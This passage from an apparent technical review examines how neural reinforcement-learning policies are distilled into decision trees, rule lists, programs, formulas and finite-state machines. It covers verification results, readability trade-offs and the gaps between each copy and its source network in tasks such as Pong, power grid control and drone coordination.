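Their other results are narrower. For a cart-pole task in which the cart must also move to the right, a tree with a single test and two leaves earned the full 200 points. Z3 proved that, under a linear approximation of the physics, this tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps if the pole starts close to upright. For ordinary cart-pole, the researchers wanted to prove that the system settles at its target. Neither the network nor the tree extracted from it has this property, because the reward only requires the pole not to fall. So they extracted a new tree from a controller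 built with methods from control theory, and proved stability for a small region around the target.

Nobody has proved anything about winning at Atari Pong, for which no equations of motion were available. Only the tree's robustness could be checked, meaning how far the inputs can shift before its action changes. This check took under three seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same states with a comparable network, and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

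All these proofs are about the tree, so they are useful only if the tree is deployed in place of the network. The toy Pong counterexample was not a counterexample for the original network, although the researchers cannot rule out others. Copying can therefore introduce faults that the network doesn't have, or remove faults that it does.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to apply results about the trees to the original network. They distilled policies for teams of simulated drones that exchange messages while capturing targets on a grid. The trees chose the same action as the network in 97.9% of cases. In a formal model built from the trees, the probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%.

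In the worst case, every disagreement over a 200-step episode causes a collision. The paper's bound on the network's collision probability is therefore $0.003+200\times0.021\approx4.2$, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Farooq and Iqbal instead ran the network for 10,000 episodes and measured a collision rate of 0.2%. That is reassuring, but this evidence about the network comes from a simulation they could have run without a tree. The formal model also includes estimates of how neighbouring drones behave, so even its figure for the trees is not a strict guarantee.

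The match was looser for other properties. The model's estimated probability that the team captures every target in time was 43.8%, while the network achieved this in 48.2% of episodes. Most of the disagreements between tree and network were in crowded areas, and only 7% were in states close to a collision. Whether a result for the tree also holds for the network seems to depend on where the two disagree as well as how often.

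### Trees for larger tasks

Published trees have from two to several thousand leaves. The table lists the number of leaves for some of them, calculated from the number of nodes where necessary. Returns are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Study | Leaves | Tree's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving right | Bastani and colleagues | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 16 | 250 | 250 |
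| Atari Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a running robot | Bastani and colleagues | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The robot's tree needs so many leaves partly because the robot's actions are continuous. Each leaf of an ordinary tree gives one fixed output, so the tree needs many leaves to approximate a smoothly changing force closely.

*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) copies a neural network that controls a power grid into a decision tree. The network runs a simulated grid with 14 substations and chooses among 219 actions, which relieve overloaded lines by changing how equipment is connected. Dmitruka and Freivalds trained the tree by plain imitation, recording only states in which some line was above 85% of its limit, and capped it at 100 leaves. The tree matched the network's first choice in 78.3%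 of test states and chose one of the network's top three actions in 99.9%.

The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two actions account for much of what the network does and a single leaf near the top of the tree, which always gives the most common action, covers 89.6% of the samples. The paper doesn't report how often a student that always chose that action would pick one of the network's top three.

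In 100 test episodes, the tree collected a mean reward of 5,584 against the network's 4,530, and kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 episodes against the network's 37. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the half-trained network loses reward because it picks its actions at random from its probabilities, while the tree always picks the same action for the same input. Running the network with its most probable action every time would have tested this, but they report no such run. In one episode, however, the tree briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit.

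An engineer who read the tree to learn which inputs the network depends on would probably get the wrong answer. The researchers tested both policies by shuffling the values of one input at a time and measuring the effect. The network depended mostly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mostly on which equipment was connected where. Shuffling can mislead when inputs are correlated, as these surely are, but the difference is large.

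Many trees are also bigger than they need to be. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, built trees of up to 1,024 leaves for ten control tasks and then pruned them. They took their extraction method from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper by Kohler and several of the same colleagues. Before any pruning, most of the trees performed about as well as their teachers. The exceptions were two robot tasks, the half-cheetah, where the tree scored 5,023 against its teacher's 8,898, and a walking robot, where it scored 1,815 against 3,917.

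Their best pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and runs the smaller tree to measure the reward. If the reward drops too far, the method restores the nodes and tries removing fewer. This check is necessary because a rarely used branch can be vital, which is also why VIPER uses weights. The check works only if the test episodes include the rare situation; otherwise, a branch needed in an emergency looks unnecessary.

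On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the full tree of 1,024 leaves scored 236.5. The score fell to 137.9 with 116 leaves but was 206.4 with only 32, which is most of the full tree's score. Scores varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of around 90 to 160, so the dip and recovery may be partly noise.

### When a tree stops being readable

Zachary Lipton distinguished between working out a single decision of a model by hand and reading the whole model. Trees make the first much easier than the second. A drone tree in Farooq and Iqbal's study has about 1,800 tests, but no decision takes more than 15 of them. The power grid tree is easier to read in full because it has only 99 tests, although a single decision can take up to 18.

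Kohler and colleagues measure the two standards without human readers. They rewrite each policy as a Python program without loops or array operations, then record how long it takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. Trees rate as easier to interpret than networks by running time, but by size a small network can beat a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between simplicity and reward was a tree on Pong and a small network on LunarLander. These measurements reflect the effort of reading a policy but not how well a reader understands it, which for a tree depends largely on what the tests are about.

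Existing studies with human readers cannot show at what size a tree becomes too large for readers, because they did not vary the size of the tree. The Ms. Pac-Man tree that Qian and Zhao showed to their participants came from only 36 labelled states, so it can have at most 36 leaves. Each participant completed four trials. *ReShap* (2026) describes a very similar study with 50 participants, again with one game and one tree. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as a proxy for readability, but say that only user studies can confirm whether this works.

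Without such data, we can still consider what a reader would have to do. To check that a policy never accelerates towards an obstacle, they would have to find every leaf that gives that action and trace the tests leading to it. This is feasible for the 16 leaves of toy Pong but would be tedious with 100. A tree with 1,800 leaves is better suited to a solver, and Farooq and Iqbal use one to check their full trees. For human auditors, they suggest extracting the branches that lead to likely collisions, which have 8 to 15 nodes.

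A tree's size also depends partly on how well it has to perform. In Atari Pong, a VIPER tree with 127 nodes scores 20, while the tree with a perfect score of 21 has 769 nodes, so the last point makes the tree six times as large. If the purpose is to understand roughly how the agent plays, the smaller tree is surely the better choice.

### Someone has to name the inputs

The trees described so far mostly test convenient inputs, such as the ball's position or the load on a line. A network that plays Atari from the screen has no such inputs. In Qian and Zhao's experiments, it receives four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values. Each test in a tree fitted to those values could only check whether one pixel is brighter than some threshold. If the ball moved slightly to the left, that pixel would no longer carry information about the ball, and the tree would need a different test.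 Such a tree would be enormous, and a reader could not make sense of even a small piece of it.

Somebody therefore has to supply named quantities first. The teacher network that Bastani and colleagues used for Atari Pong plays from images, but their tree receives the position and motion of the ball and paddle, which a separate step extracts from the screen. Kohler and colleagues use versions of the Atari games that list the objects on the screen. The submarine game Seaquest still has 180 input numbers in this form, and none of their simple policies could solve it. Qian and Zhao keep the tree short by having a network compress the screen into 16 numbers, but these numbers are unnamed.

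Even when the inputs are meaningful, the choice of quantities has a large effect on the tree's size. Suppose the right action in Pong depends on whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and that both positions are whole numbers from 1 to 30. An ordinary tree can compare each position with a fixed threshold but cannot compare the two positions with each other. It has to approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase, and it needs at least 59 leaves to get every case right. If the difference between the two positions is an input, the tree needs only two leaves. The toy Pong tree works with 16 leaves, presumably because the paddle is wide enough for a coarser staircase to suffice. Some trees avoid the problem by testing weighted sums of several inputs, but people find those trees harder to read.

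Farooq and Iqbal found that better inputs improved their trees more than extra depth did. Trees given the 14 numbers that each drone observes matched the network's action 78.2% of the time. Agreement rose to 97.9% when trees with the same maximum depth were given 50 features that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target, the messages received from neighbours, and the time remaining. Increasing the maximum depth from 15 to 20 more than doubled the trees' size but raised agreement by only 0.4 percentage points.

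The drawback of good features is that part of the knowledge comes from their designer, as with the hand-built route search in the key-and-door program. The tree also cannot include anything the designer left out.

The proofs also do not cover the step that produces the named quantities. A verified Pong tree moves the paddle correctly for the ball position it receives. The proof remains valid if the software that reads the screen mistakes a reflection for the ball, but the tree will then move the paddle to the wrong place.

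## Extracting logical rules and programs

Logical rules and programs can directly express relations such as "the ball is to the left of the paddle". An ordinary decision tree needs many leaves to approximate even a relation this simple.

### What a variable adds

Suppose a grid contains keys and locked doors in six colours, and each key opens only doors of its own colour. One rule covers every case:

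$$\text{open}(X) \leftarrow \text{door}(X),\ \text{in\_front}(X),\ \text{key}(Y),\ \text{holding}(Y),\ \text{same\_colour}(X,Y)$$

The agent opens $X$ if $X$ is a door in front of it and it is holding a key $Y$ of the same colour. $X$ and $Y$ are variables, which can stand for any object. Logicians call a rule of this form a first-order clause. To apply the rule, a Prolog system looks for objects that make all the conditions on the right true, then puts them into the action on the left.

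A threshold tree has no variables, so it needs separate branches to test whether the key and door are both red, both blue, and so on. If someone adds a seventh colour, the clause still works but the tree has no branch for it. A designer could give the tree an input for "the key matches the door", but would have to think of it in advance.

The clause from the key-and-door task, $\text{act}(s, \text{move}(D)) \leftarrow \text{dir\_to}(s, \text{key}, D)$, uses variables in a more limited way. $D$ stands for a direction, so one clause replaces four ("if the key is to the left, move left", and so on). A tree that receives the key's direction as an input can make the same choices with four leaves.

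Some rules look first-order but have no more power than a tree. Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks*, extracted rules from networks that play Wumpus World, a small grid with gold, hidden pits and a monster called the Wumpus. The agent feels a breeze next to a pit and smells a stench next to the Wumpus. A typical rule is

$$\forall s\ \ \neg\text{stench}(s) \wedge \text{glitter}(s) \rightarrow \text{grab}(s)$$

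The agent grabs the gold in any square $s$ that has glitter but no stench. The rule's only variable is the agent's current square, so the rule doesn't relate one thing to another. It is a branch of a decision tree written in logical notation, and the researchers did extract these rules from decision trees.

Pawlicki and colleagues also wrote a Prolog agent by hand, and its rules do relate squares to one another. If the agent smells a stench and has ruled out all but one of the neighbouring squares, it concludes that the Wumpus is in the remaining one. It shoots only when it is certain of the location. They fitted a tree to this agent too, using only its immediate perceptions. The tree predicts about 70% of the agent's actions, but none of its nine rules ends in shooting, because it lacks the agent's deductions about other squares.

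The trees for the networks were about as accurate. Depending on the network, four to seven of the 12 or 13 extracted rules matched one of the Prolog agent's. This is weak evidence of similar reasoning, partly because the researchers counted two rules as a match if they shared at least 60% of the conditions that appeared in either, regardless of the action. By this standard, two of the Prolog agent's own rules match each other, although one ends in grabbing the gold and the other in turning.

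### Growing a rule list from a network's choices

Garrido-Merchán extracts clauses with variables from a trained network in three stages. The first stage records the network's most probable action in every state the agent can reach (16,944 states in the key-and-door task). The student therefore can't reach a state missing from its training examples, which can happen in plain imitation. The method also records how often the network visits each state, so that common states count for more.

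The second stage builds an ordered list of clauses using a method like FOIL, an algorithm that Ross Quinlan published in 1990. It starts each clause with an action and no conditions, then adds up to three conditions that separate the states where the network takes that action from the rest. It scores each candidate clause by multiplying its coverage by its precision.

Suppose 100 equally common states remain, and the network opens the door in ten of them. If coverage is the number of states in which the clause gives the network's action, the scores could develop like this:

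| Conditions for "open the door" | States where the clause applies | States where it is right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 10 × 0.10 = 1 |
| Next to the door | 25 | 10 | 10 × 0.40 = 4 |
| Next to the door, carrying the key | 10 | 10 | 10 × 1.00 = 10 |

The algorithm adds the best clause to the list, sets aside the states that clause covers, and repeats the search on the rest. It ends the list with a default action for any state that no clause covers.

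When the program runs, the first clause whose conditions hold determines the action. One of the finished programs, from a run in which Garrido-Merchán stopped the network's training early, comes to this in plain English:

1. If there is a route to the goal, follow it.
2. If you are on the key, the door is closed and the goal is in the other room, pick up the key.
3. If there is a route to the key, follow it.
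4. If you are next to the door and carrying the key, open the door.
5. If you are carrying the key, go to the door.
6. If you are not next to the door, pick up.
7. Otherwise, move up.
8. Otherwise, move right.

The first five clauses form a sensible strategy, but their meaning depends on their order. Clause 3 sends the agent to the key only if there is no route to the goal, because otherwise clause 1 applies first. To understand a clause near the end of a long list, a reader has to remember all the earlier ones.

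The useless parts of the program are also easy to see. Clause 8 can never apply, because clause 7 has no conditions. Clauses 6 and 7 look unnecessary too, since one of the first five seems to apply in every situation the task allows.

### Editing the program until it beats its teacher

The third stage changes the list by adding, removing or reordering clauses. After each change, it calculates the program's exact return and keeps the change only if the return rises by at least a fixed margin $\tau$. The return cannot exceed the best possible value $J_{\max}$, so the process must stop after at most $(J_{\max}-J_0)/\tau$ accepted edits, where $J_0$ is the starting return. With a starting return of 0.498, a maximum of 0.812 and a margin of 0.01, the limit is 31 edits. No single available edit can improve the final program by the margin, although a combination of edits might.

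All fifteen programs distilled from fully trained networks had six clauses each and already achieved the best possible return, so they needed no edits. Programs distilled from networks whose training stopped early had an average return of 0.603 over the middle half of the runs. After at most two edits each, all but one reached the maximum of 0.8122, and the remaining one reached 0.8108.

Finding a useful edit at random can take many attempts. On three of the weak programs, the search evaluated 65, 98 and 57 candidates. Garrido-Merchán also asked Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, to diagnose and repair these three programs. Claude found that the clause for walking to the key did not apply next to the door, so an agent standing there without the key got stuck. It proposed four edits, all of which were accepted, and all three programs became optimal. This was a small trial in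 an interactive session that cannot be repeated exactly, but Claude's edits had to raise the exact return, just as the random ones did.

Edits like these make the program a less faithful description of the network because they remove the network's mistakes. The undertrained networks reached the goal only about 70% of the time when they took their most probable actions, while the edited programs always reached it.

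An auditor should therefore have the unedited program and the list of edits. Each edit points to states where the copied behaviour loses reward, and the auditor can use the first-stage records to check whether the network made the mistake there or the rule learner introduced it.

### Where relations help and where they don't

In the transfer test from the second section, the Prolog list had a median of nine clauses and earned 0.947 on the 6×6 grid and 0.988 on the 16×16 grid. The trees that used absolute coordinates earned nothing there. They were also much larger, with medians of 359 and 387 leaves for the two tree-fitting methods, because they had to list positions one by one.

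The trees that used relations needed only 17 and 14 leaves and transferred as well as the Prolog list, so the transfer depends on the relational vocabulary, not on the use of clauses. Because Garrido-Merchán wrote that vocabulary by hand, the method mainly recovered the network's order of priorities: the goal if it is reachable, then the key, then the door.

The eight-clause list that the paper prints for this task appears to have a fault. One clause makes the agent try to open the door whenever it is facing it, with or without the key, and this clause comes before the one for walking to the key. An agent facing the locked door without the key would therefore keep trying to open it until time ran out. The situation must be rare, since the average success rate on the largest grid was 100%. Still, a reader can find the problem in the list in a minute, and finding it in the network's 12,038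 parameters would be much harder.

Some tasks, such as CartPole, have no objects to relate. The CartPole policy receives four numbers that describe the cart and the pole, so the rules can only compare each number with thresholds. The rule lists scored lower than both CART and VIPER trees in all fifteen runs, on average by 78.5 points against CART and 76.2 against VIPER, out of a maximum score of 500.

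Those averages combine six settings, which divide the range of each input into two to twelve intervals. With twelve intervals, the rule list scored 479.6 and the network 489.8, so the coarser settings account for much of the gap. With two, a list of nine clauses agreed with the network in about 90% of states but scored only about 210, because its small errors built up over a long episode.

The lists also lost every run on Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part arm upwards, though by only about 15 points. The paper generously counts this as a match. Better thresholds don't seem to help either. When Garrido-Merchán gave the lists the kind of thresholds that a tree would choose, their CartPole scores fell by an average of 47.6.

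### How many rules a threshold list needs

Garrido-Merchán also proves how accuracy depends on the number of intervals, $B$. With $d$ inputs, the thresholds divide the possible states into $B^d$ cells. A rule list can give each cell only one action, so errors occur only in cells that the network's decision boundary passes through.

Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose the network chooses "right" if $x_1+x_2\ge1$ and "left" otherwise. The boundary is a diagonal that passes through $B$ of the $B^2$ cells and cuts each in half. Whichever action the list gives such a cell, it is wrong in half of it, which is an area of $1/(2B^2)$. The total disagreement is therefore

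$$B\times\frac{1}{2B^2}=\frac{1}{2B}$$

With ten intervals the disagreement rate is 5%, and with 100 it is 0.5%. The general theorem bounds the best list's disagreement rate by $C/B$, for some constant $C$, if the boundary is reasonably smooth and the network's states are not too concentrated in one place. For a straight boundary that slants across the inputs, the rate also cannot fall faster than $1/B$.

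The cost of a higher $B$ is that the boundary passes through more cells, in proportion to $B^{d-1}$. Ignoring constant factors, the numbers are:

| Intervals per input | Cells on the boundary, 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 20 | 20 | 8,000 | 1.28 billion |
| 100 | 100 | 1 million | 100 trillion |

Halving the error requires twice as many intervals. With two inputs this doubles the number of boundary cells, but with eight inputs it multiplies the number by 128.

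The number of rules can grow just as quickly, but it doesn't have to. The paper states its lower bound for any straight boundary that slants across at least two inputs, but its proof is based on counting cells, and one rule can cover many cells. If the decision depends on only two of eight inputs, the rules can ignore the other six, and the list needs about as many rules as in the two-input case. The exponent therefore depends on how many inputs affect the decision, not on the total number of inputs.

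Actual lists are far shorter than the worst case. For LunarLander, which has eight inputs, the list with $B=12$ had about 300 clauses, compared with a worst case of $12^7$, or about 36 million. But it agreed with the network in only about 78% of states and scored 155 to the network's 221, even though its training examples included states that the list had reached. The theorem describes the best possible list, which a step-by-step search may not find.

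The return gap also closes as $B$ grows, but the worst-case bound from the second section guarantees a small gap only when $B$ is very large. For the diagonal example, with $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the return gap is at most $10{,}000/B$, so guaranteeing a gap of less than 1 would take more than 10,000 intervals per input. A program that can add the two inputs needs only one test, $x_1+x_2\ge1$, and makes no errors.

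### Searching for programs with a network as guide

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for short programs of this kind that could drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Searching directly for programs that earn high rewards is difficult because a small change to a program can send the car into a wall. The researchers therefore trained a network first and then searched for programs that imitated it, which gave them feedback on each action instead of on a whole lap.

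The search also needs a sketch, a template that the researchers write by hand. Theirs allows "if" statements and PID controllers, a standard engineering formula that combines the current error, the recent total error and the rate of change. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Drive a lap with the current program and record what the network would have done at each point.
2. List programs that are similar to the current one and fit the sketch, giving priority to short ones.
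3. Adjust their numbers and choose the one closest to the network's actions.
4. Measure its reward, and stop if it is no better than before.

One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only two of the 29 sensors. If $r$ is the engine speed on the simulator's scale and $e$ is the target speed minus $r$, the program computes

$$3.97\,e_{\text{now}}+0.01\sum e+48.79\,(r_{\text{previous}}-r_{\text{now}})$$

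The sum covers the last five readings. The target is 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. At a steady engine speed of 0.42, the result is about 0.08 in the middle of the track and −0.08 elsewhere, so the car speeds up when it is centred and eases off otherwise.

The lap times, in minutes and seconds, show how much each ingredient contributes:

| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
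|---|---|---|
| Network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program found with the network's help | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| The same, without "if" statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | None |

In the twelve hours allowed, the search without the sketch found no program that could complete a lap. The search also failed when the researchers recorded the network's actions only on the network's own laps, and not in the situations the programs got into. On the easier track, the "if" statement in the acceleration program makes almost no difference to the time, although it looks meaningful to a reader.

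The programs were slower than the network but more robust. They completed all four unfamiliar test tracks, while the network crashed on every one. They also steered much more smoothly. On the Speedway, their steering varied less than a quarter as much as the network's. This is an advantage if the program replaces the network, but it also means the program does not describe how the network drives.

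A year later, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) addressed a weakness of this approach. If no short program can imitate the network well, the best imitation may drive badly, even though a different program would do much better. The paper's method, PROPEL, therefore develops the two together. It starts with a program and trains a network to add corrections to the program's actions so that the reward increases. It then fits a new program to the combined behaviour, discards the old corrections, and repeats. On three control tasks, including TORCS, the researchers report that PROPEL performed significantly better than earlier methods for learning programs.

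They also prove that imperfect imitation doesn't accumulate from round to round. After $T$ rounds, the programs' average shortfall from the best possible program is of the order of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}+\epsilon}+\beta$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error in fitting each program, and $\sigma$ and $\beta$ are the random and systematic errors in estimating how to improve the policy. More rounds reduce only the $1/T$ term.

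PROPEL's proof assumes that a blend of two policies performs at least as well as the average of their separate performances. Driving tasks can easily violate this assumption. One policy may pass an obstacle on the left and another on the right, but a policy that averages their steering drives straight into it. PROPEL's program also doesn't describe a fixed teacher, because PROPEL uses the network only to help find a better program.

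Later work simplified the search. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) starts from a trained network and repeatedly makes small changes to a program that imitates it. On a pendulum swing-up task, it found simple programs that performed almost as well as the network.

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) shows that for some programming languages no such search is necessary. Its networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum or zero, whichever is larger. Once we know which units output zero, the rest of the network is an ordinary linear formula. A small network can therefore be rewritten as nested "if" statements, with a linear formula at the end of each branch.

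A full translation of this kind behaves exactly like the network, so its agreement rate is 100% and its return gap is zero, but it can be very long. Two units allow up to four combinations of zero and non-zero outputs, ten allow up to 1,024, and 256 allow too many to write down. The tests are also hard to read because they use weighted sums of several inputs.

### Formulas as policies

For tasks with continuous actions, a single formula may be enough. Landajuela and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to write formulas one symbol at a time. They run each formula as a policy and use its return to train the network to write better ones. The resulting formula then controls the system without the network. Across eight benchmark tasks, the formulas had a better average rank and a better average score than seven deep reinforcement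 learning algorithms. Readable policies therefore don't always perform worse than neural networks, at least on control tasks that suit short formulas.

This search starts afresh for each task. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (Wang, Bulitko and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, in advance to look at examples of an agent's behaviour and write a matching formula. The training data are easy to produce. The researchers took about 450,000 randomly generated formulas, ran them on random inputs, and trained the transformer to recover each formula from its inputs and outputs.

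The transformer was tested on simulated creatures that live on a grid and eat grass. Each creature has a small network with 300 weights that receives 11 numbers, such as the amount of grass in each direction, and chooses whether to move or stay. The networks came from evolution instead of reinforcement learning, but the extraction problem is the same. The transformer took an average of 0.63 or 4.08 seconds per creature, depending on how many alternatives it considered at once. In both cases, its formulas were more accurate on average than those of a genetic algorithm that ran for 45 minutes.

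The paper charts these averages without stating them, but it describes one creature in detail. The transformer summarised its network as

$$\text{argmax}(g_{\leftarrow},\,g_{\uparrow},\,g_{\rightarrow},\,a)$$

The $g$ terms are the amounts of grass to the left, above and to the right, and $a$ is the creature's age on a scale from 0 to 1. If its age is larger than all three amounts, the creature moves down. Otherwise it moves left, up or right, whichever has the most grass. The formula matched the network's action for 509 of 512 random inputs, or about 99%.

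That figure doesn't measure how often the formula would match the creature's choices during its life. The random inputs vary independently, so a newborn is as likely as an old creature, and many combinations may never occur in the simulation. But independent variation also makes the test better evidence about causes. If the network responded to some other quantity that merely rises with age in the simulation, the formula would fail on the random inputs, because there the two don't rise together.

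The sample is also biased towards formulas of this kind. Wang and colleagues tested 243 of more than 5.6 million creatures, and one requirement was that a creature chose the action with the greatest energy gain at least 75% of the time. Such behaviour is easy to write as "go where there is most grass". The transformer can only write formulas of up to 30 symbols in the language it was designed for, so it would still give a network with a more complicated strategy a short formula, but a less accurate one.

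The researchers hope that creatures could use such formulas to teach one another. In an early experiment, creatures seemed to live longer when they retrained their networks on formulas, but the researchers had supplied the only formula available, "move towards the most grass". The benefit disappeared in a larger world where the transformer could write any formula in its language. The transformer has 5.4 million weights, about 18,000 times as many as a creature's network. Distillation uses no energy in the simulation. If it did, a creature would die after distilling its policy once.

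## Extracting finite-state machines from policies with memory

Almost all the trees, rules and formulas described so far choose an action from what the agent can observe now, though the TORCS programs also use the last few sensor readings. That isn't enough for an agent that has to remember something it can no longer see. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, give the example of a robot that sees which side to grasp an object from and which slot to place it in, and then has to wait. If there are two sides and two slots, the robot must remember two bits during the wait, one bit after the grasp, and none after placing the object. A tree fitted to the robot's current observations would have no information about which side to grasp after the wait.

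A recurrent neural network handles such tasks by keeping a memory vector, $h_t$, which it updates at every step:

$$h_t=\delta(h_{t-1},f_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(h_t)$$

Here $f_t$ denotes the features that the network extracts from the current observation, and $\delta$ is the learned update. A finite-state machine describes both the memory and its updates. A tree fitted to $h_t$ would split on numbers that have no names, and it would leave out how the memory changes.

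### A machine with three states

Suppose an agent watches a lamp that is usually dark but sometimes flashes red or green. At every step the agent has to press the button that matches the most recent flash, or wait if there hasn't been one yet. This machine solves the task:

| Current state and its action | Red flash | Green flash | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: wait | Red | Green | None |
| Red: press the red button | Red | Green | Red |
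| Green: press the green button | Red | Green | Green |

The machine starts in the state None. At each step it moves to the state listed under the current reading, and the agent takes that state's action. This is a Moore machine, meaning that each state has one fixed action.

If the lamp flashes on one step in ten, with equal chances of red and green, the machine is always right, but a tree that sees only the current reading is right on every flash and only half of the dark steps, or 55% of the time in the long run. Adding the previous four readings raises the tree's accuracy to about 70%, because all five readings are dark 59% of the time.

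Its table is also easy to check. A dark reading never changes the state, so the agent cannot forget the last flash, however long ago it was. A recurrent network that handled 1,000 dark steps correctly could still make a mistake on the next one.

The columns show where memory matters. Within each of the "Red flash" and "Green flash" columns, every entry is the same, so the reading alone determines the action. If every column were like that, the agent would need no memory. If instead the three columns were identical, the lamp would have no effect and the agent would follow a fixed sequence of actions, which engineers call an open-loop policy.

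### Forcing the memory into discrete states

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract tables like this from trained networks. Their main tool is a quantised bottleneck, a small network that compresses a vector into a few units, rounds each unit to −1, 0 or 1, and reconstructs the original vector from the rounded values. The method has six steps:

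1. Run the trained agent and record its memory vectors and observation features.
2. Train one bottleneck to reproduce the memory vectors and another to reproduce the features.
3. Insert both into the agent's network, so that its memory and its observations have to pass through them at every step.
4. If the agent now plays worse, fine-tune the network to match the action probabilities of the original.
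5. Run the agent again. Each combination of rounded memory values counts as a state, and each combination of rounded features as an observation. Record which state follows which.
6. Minimise the machine by merging states and observations that it doesn't need to distinguish.

Rounding makes training difficult in step 2, because a small change to a unit usually leaves its rounded value unchanged and so doesn't show how to adjust the weights. Koul and colleagues therefore ignore the rounding when they calculate the adjustments.

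Step 3 matters because it makes all of the network's memory pass through the rounded values. Li and colleagues tried reading rounded values from a network that still passed its full, unrounded memory vector forward. In a task like the robot's, which requires two bits of memory, the rounded values held only 1.06 bits. The network kept the rest in the part of the unrounded vector that the researchers weren't measuring.

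Suppose the bottleneck gives the lamp agent five states: None, "red just now", "red a while ago", and the same two for green. The minimisation algorithm first groups states that share an action. It then splits any group whose members move to different groups after the same reading, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. The agent presses the red button in both red states, and the same reading always takes both states to the same group, so they merge. The green states merge for the same reason, which leaves the three-state machine above.

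Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks where they knew the smallest correct machine, and usually recovered it exactly. But small errors by the network could make the extracted machine much larger. One task was to decide whether a string contains an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, which takes four states. A bottleneck with 16 units led to the correct machine. With eight units, the network was right on 96% of strings, and the minimised machine had 115 states.

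They then applied the method to six Atari games, with bottlenecks of several sizes:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
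| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare situations that the bottlenecks reproduced badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, and the machine never pressed it.

Some of the machines were simple to interpret. In Freeway, the agent always moves up. The Bowling machine has a single observation symbol, so the policy is open-loop, with an opening sequence followed by a repeating loop. In Pong, a given observation always leads to the same next state, whatever the current state, which Koul and colleagues took to mean that the policy uses no memory.

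These results apply to the network with its bottlenecks in place, and fine-tuning may have altered that network. For Atari, the paper compares only scores, not individual actions.

### What minimisation hides

Two of the same researchers soon doubted that the minimal machines were a good way to understand a policy. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2020) found that a single state could cover moments of a game with nothing obvious in common. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state covered the start of the game, a moment with a ghost close by, and the near-empty maze at the end. Minimisation only has to preserve the machine's actions, so it can merge states that a person would want to keep apart.

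They therefore started from the large, unminimised machine and simplified only the drawing. A run of states with no branches becomes one arrow labelled with its length. Parallel arrows between two states become one, and loops the agent goes through only once become part of the run. These changes don't affect the agent's behaviour, and they keep every decision point, meaning a state where the next state depends on the observation.

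A second step, functional pruning, does change behaviour. Like Ringer and Tokic's tree pruning, it removes the least used branches as long as the machine maintains its score. The machine then takes the most common branch in place of a removed one. The table gives results for the smaller of two bottleneck sizes.

| Task | States | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score before and after pruning | Decision points in the minimal machine |
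|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500, 500 | 2 of 3 states |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1, −80.7 | 3 of 3 |
| LunarLander | 1,426 | 195 | 184 | 180.4, 172.2 | 41 of 41 |
| Boxing | 1,274 | 0 | 0 | 100, 100 | 19 of 19 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 3,060, 3,060 | 21 of 21 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820, 1,820 | 30 of 30 |

Minimisation can produce a misleading machine, as it does in Boxing. The original machine has 1,274 states and never branches, but every one of the minimal machine's 19 states does. Merging gives each state many possible successors, so the machine needs the observation to choose between them. Someone reading the minimal machine would wrongly conclude that the agent constantly reacts to its opponent.

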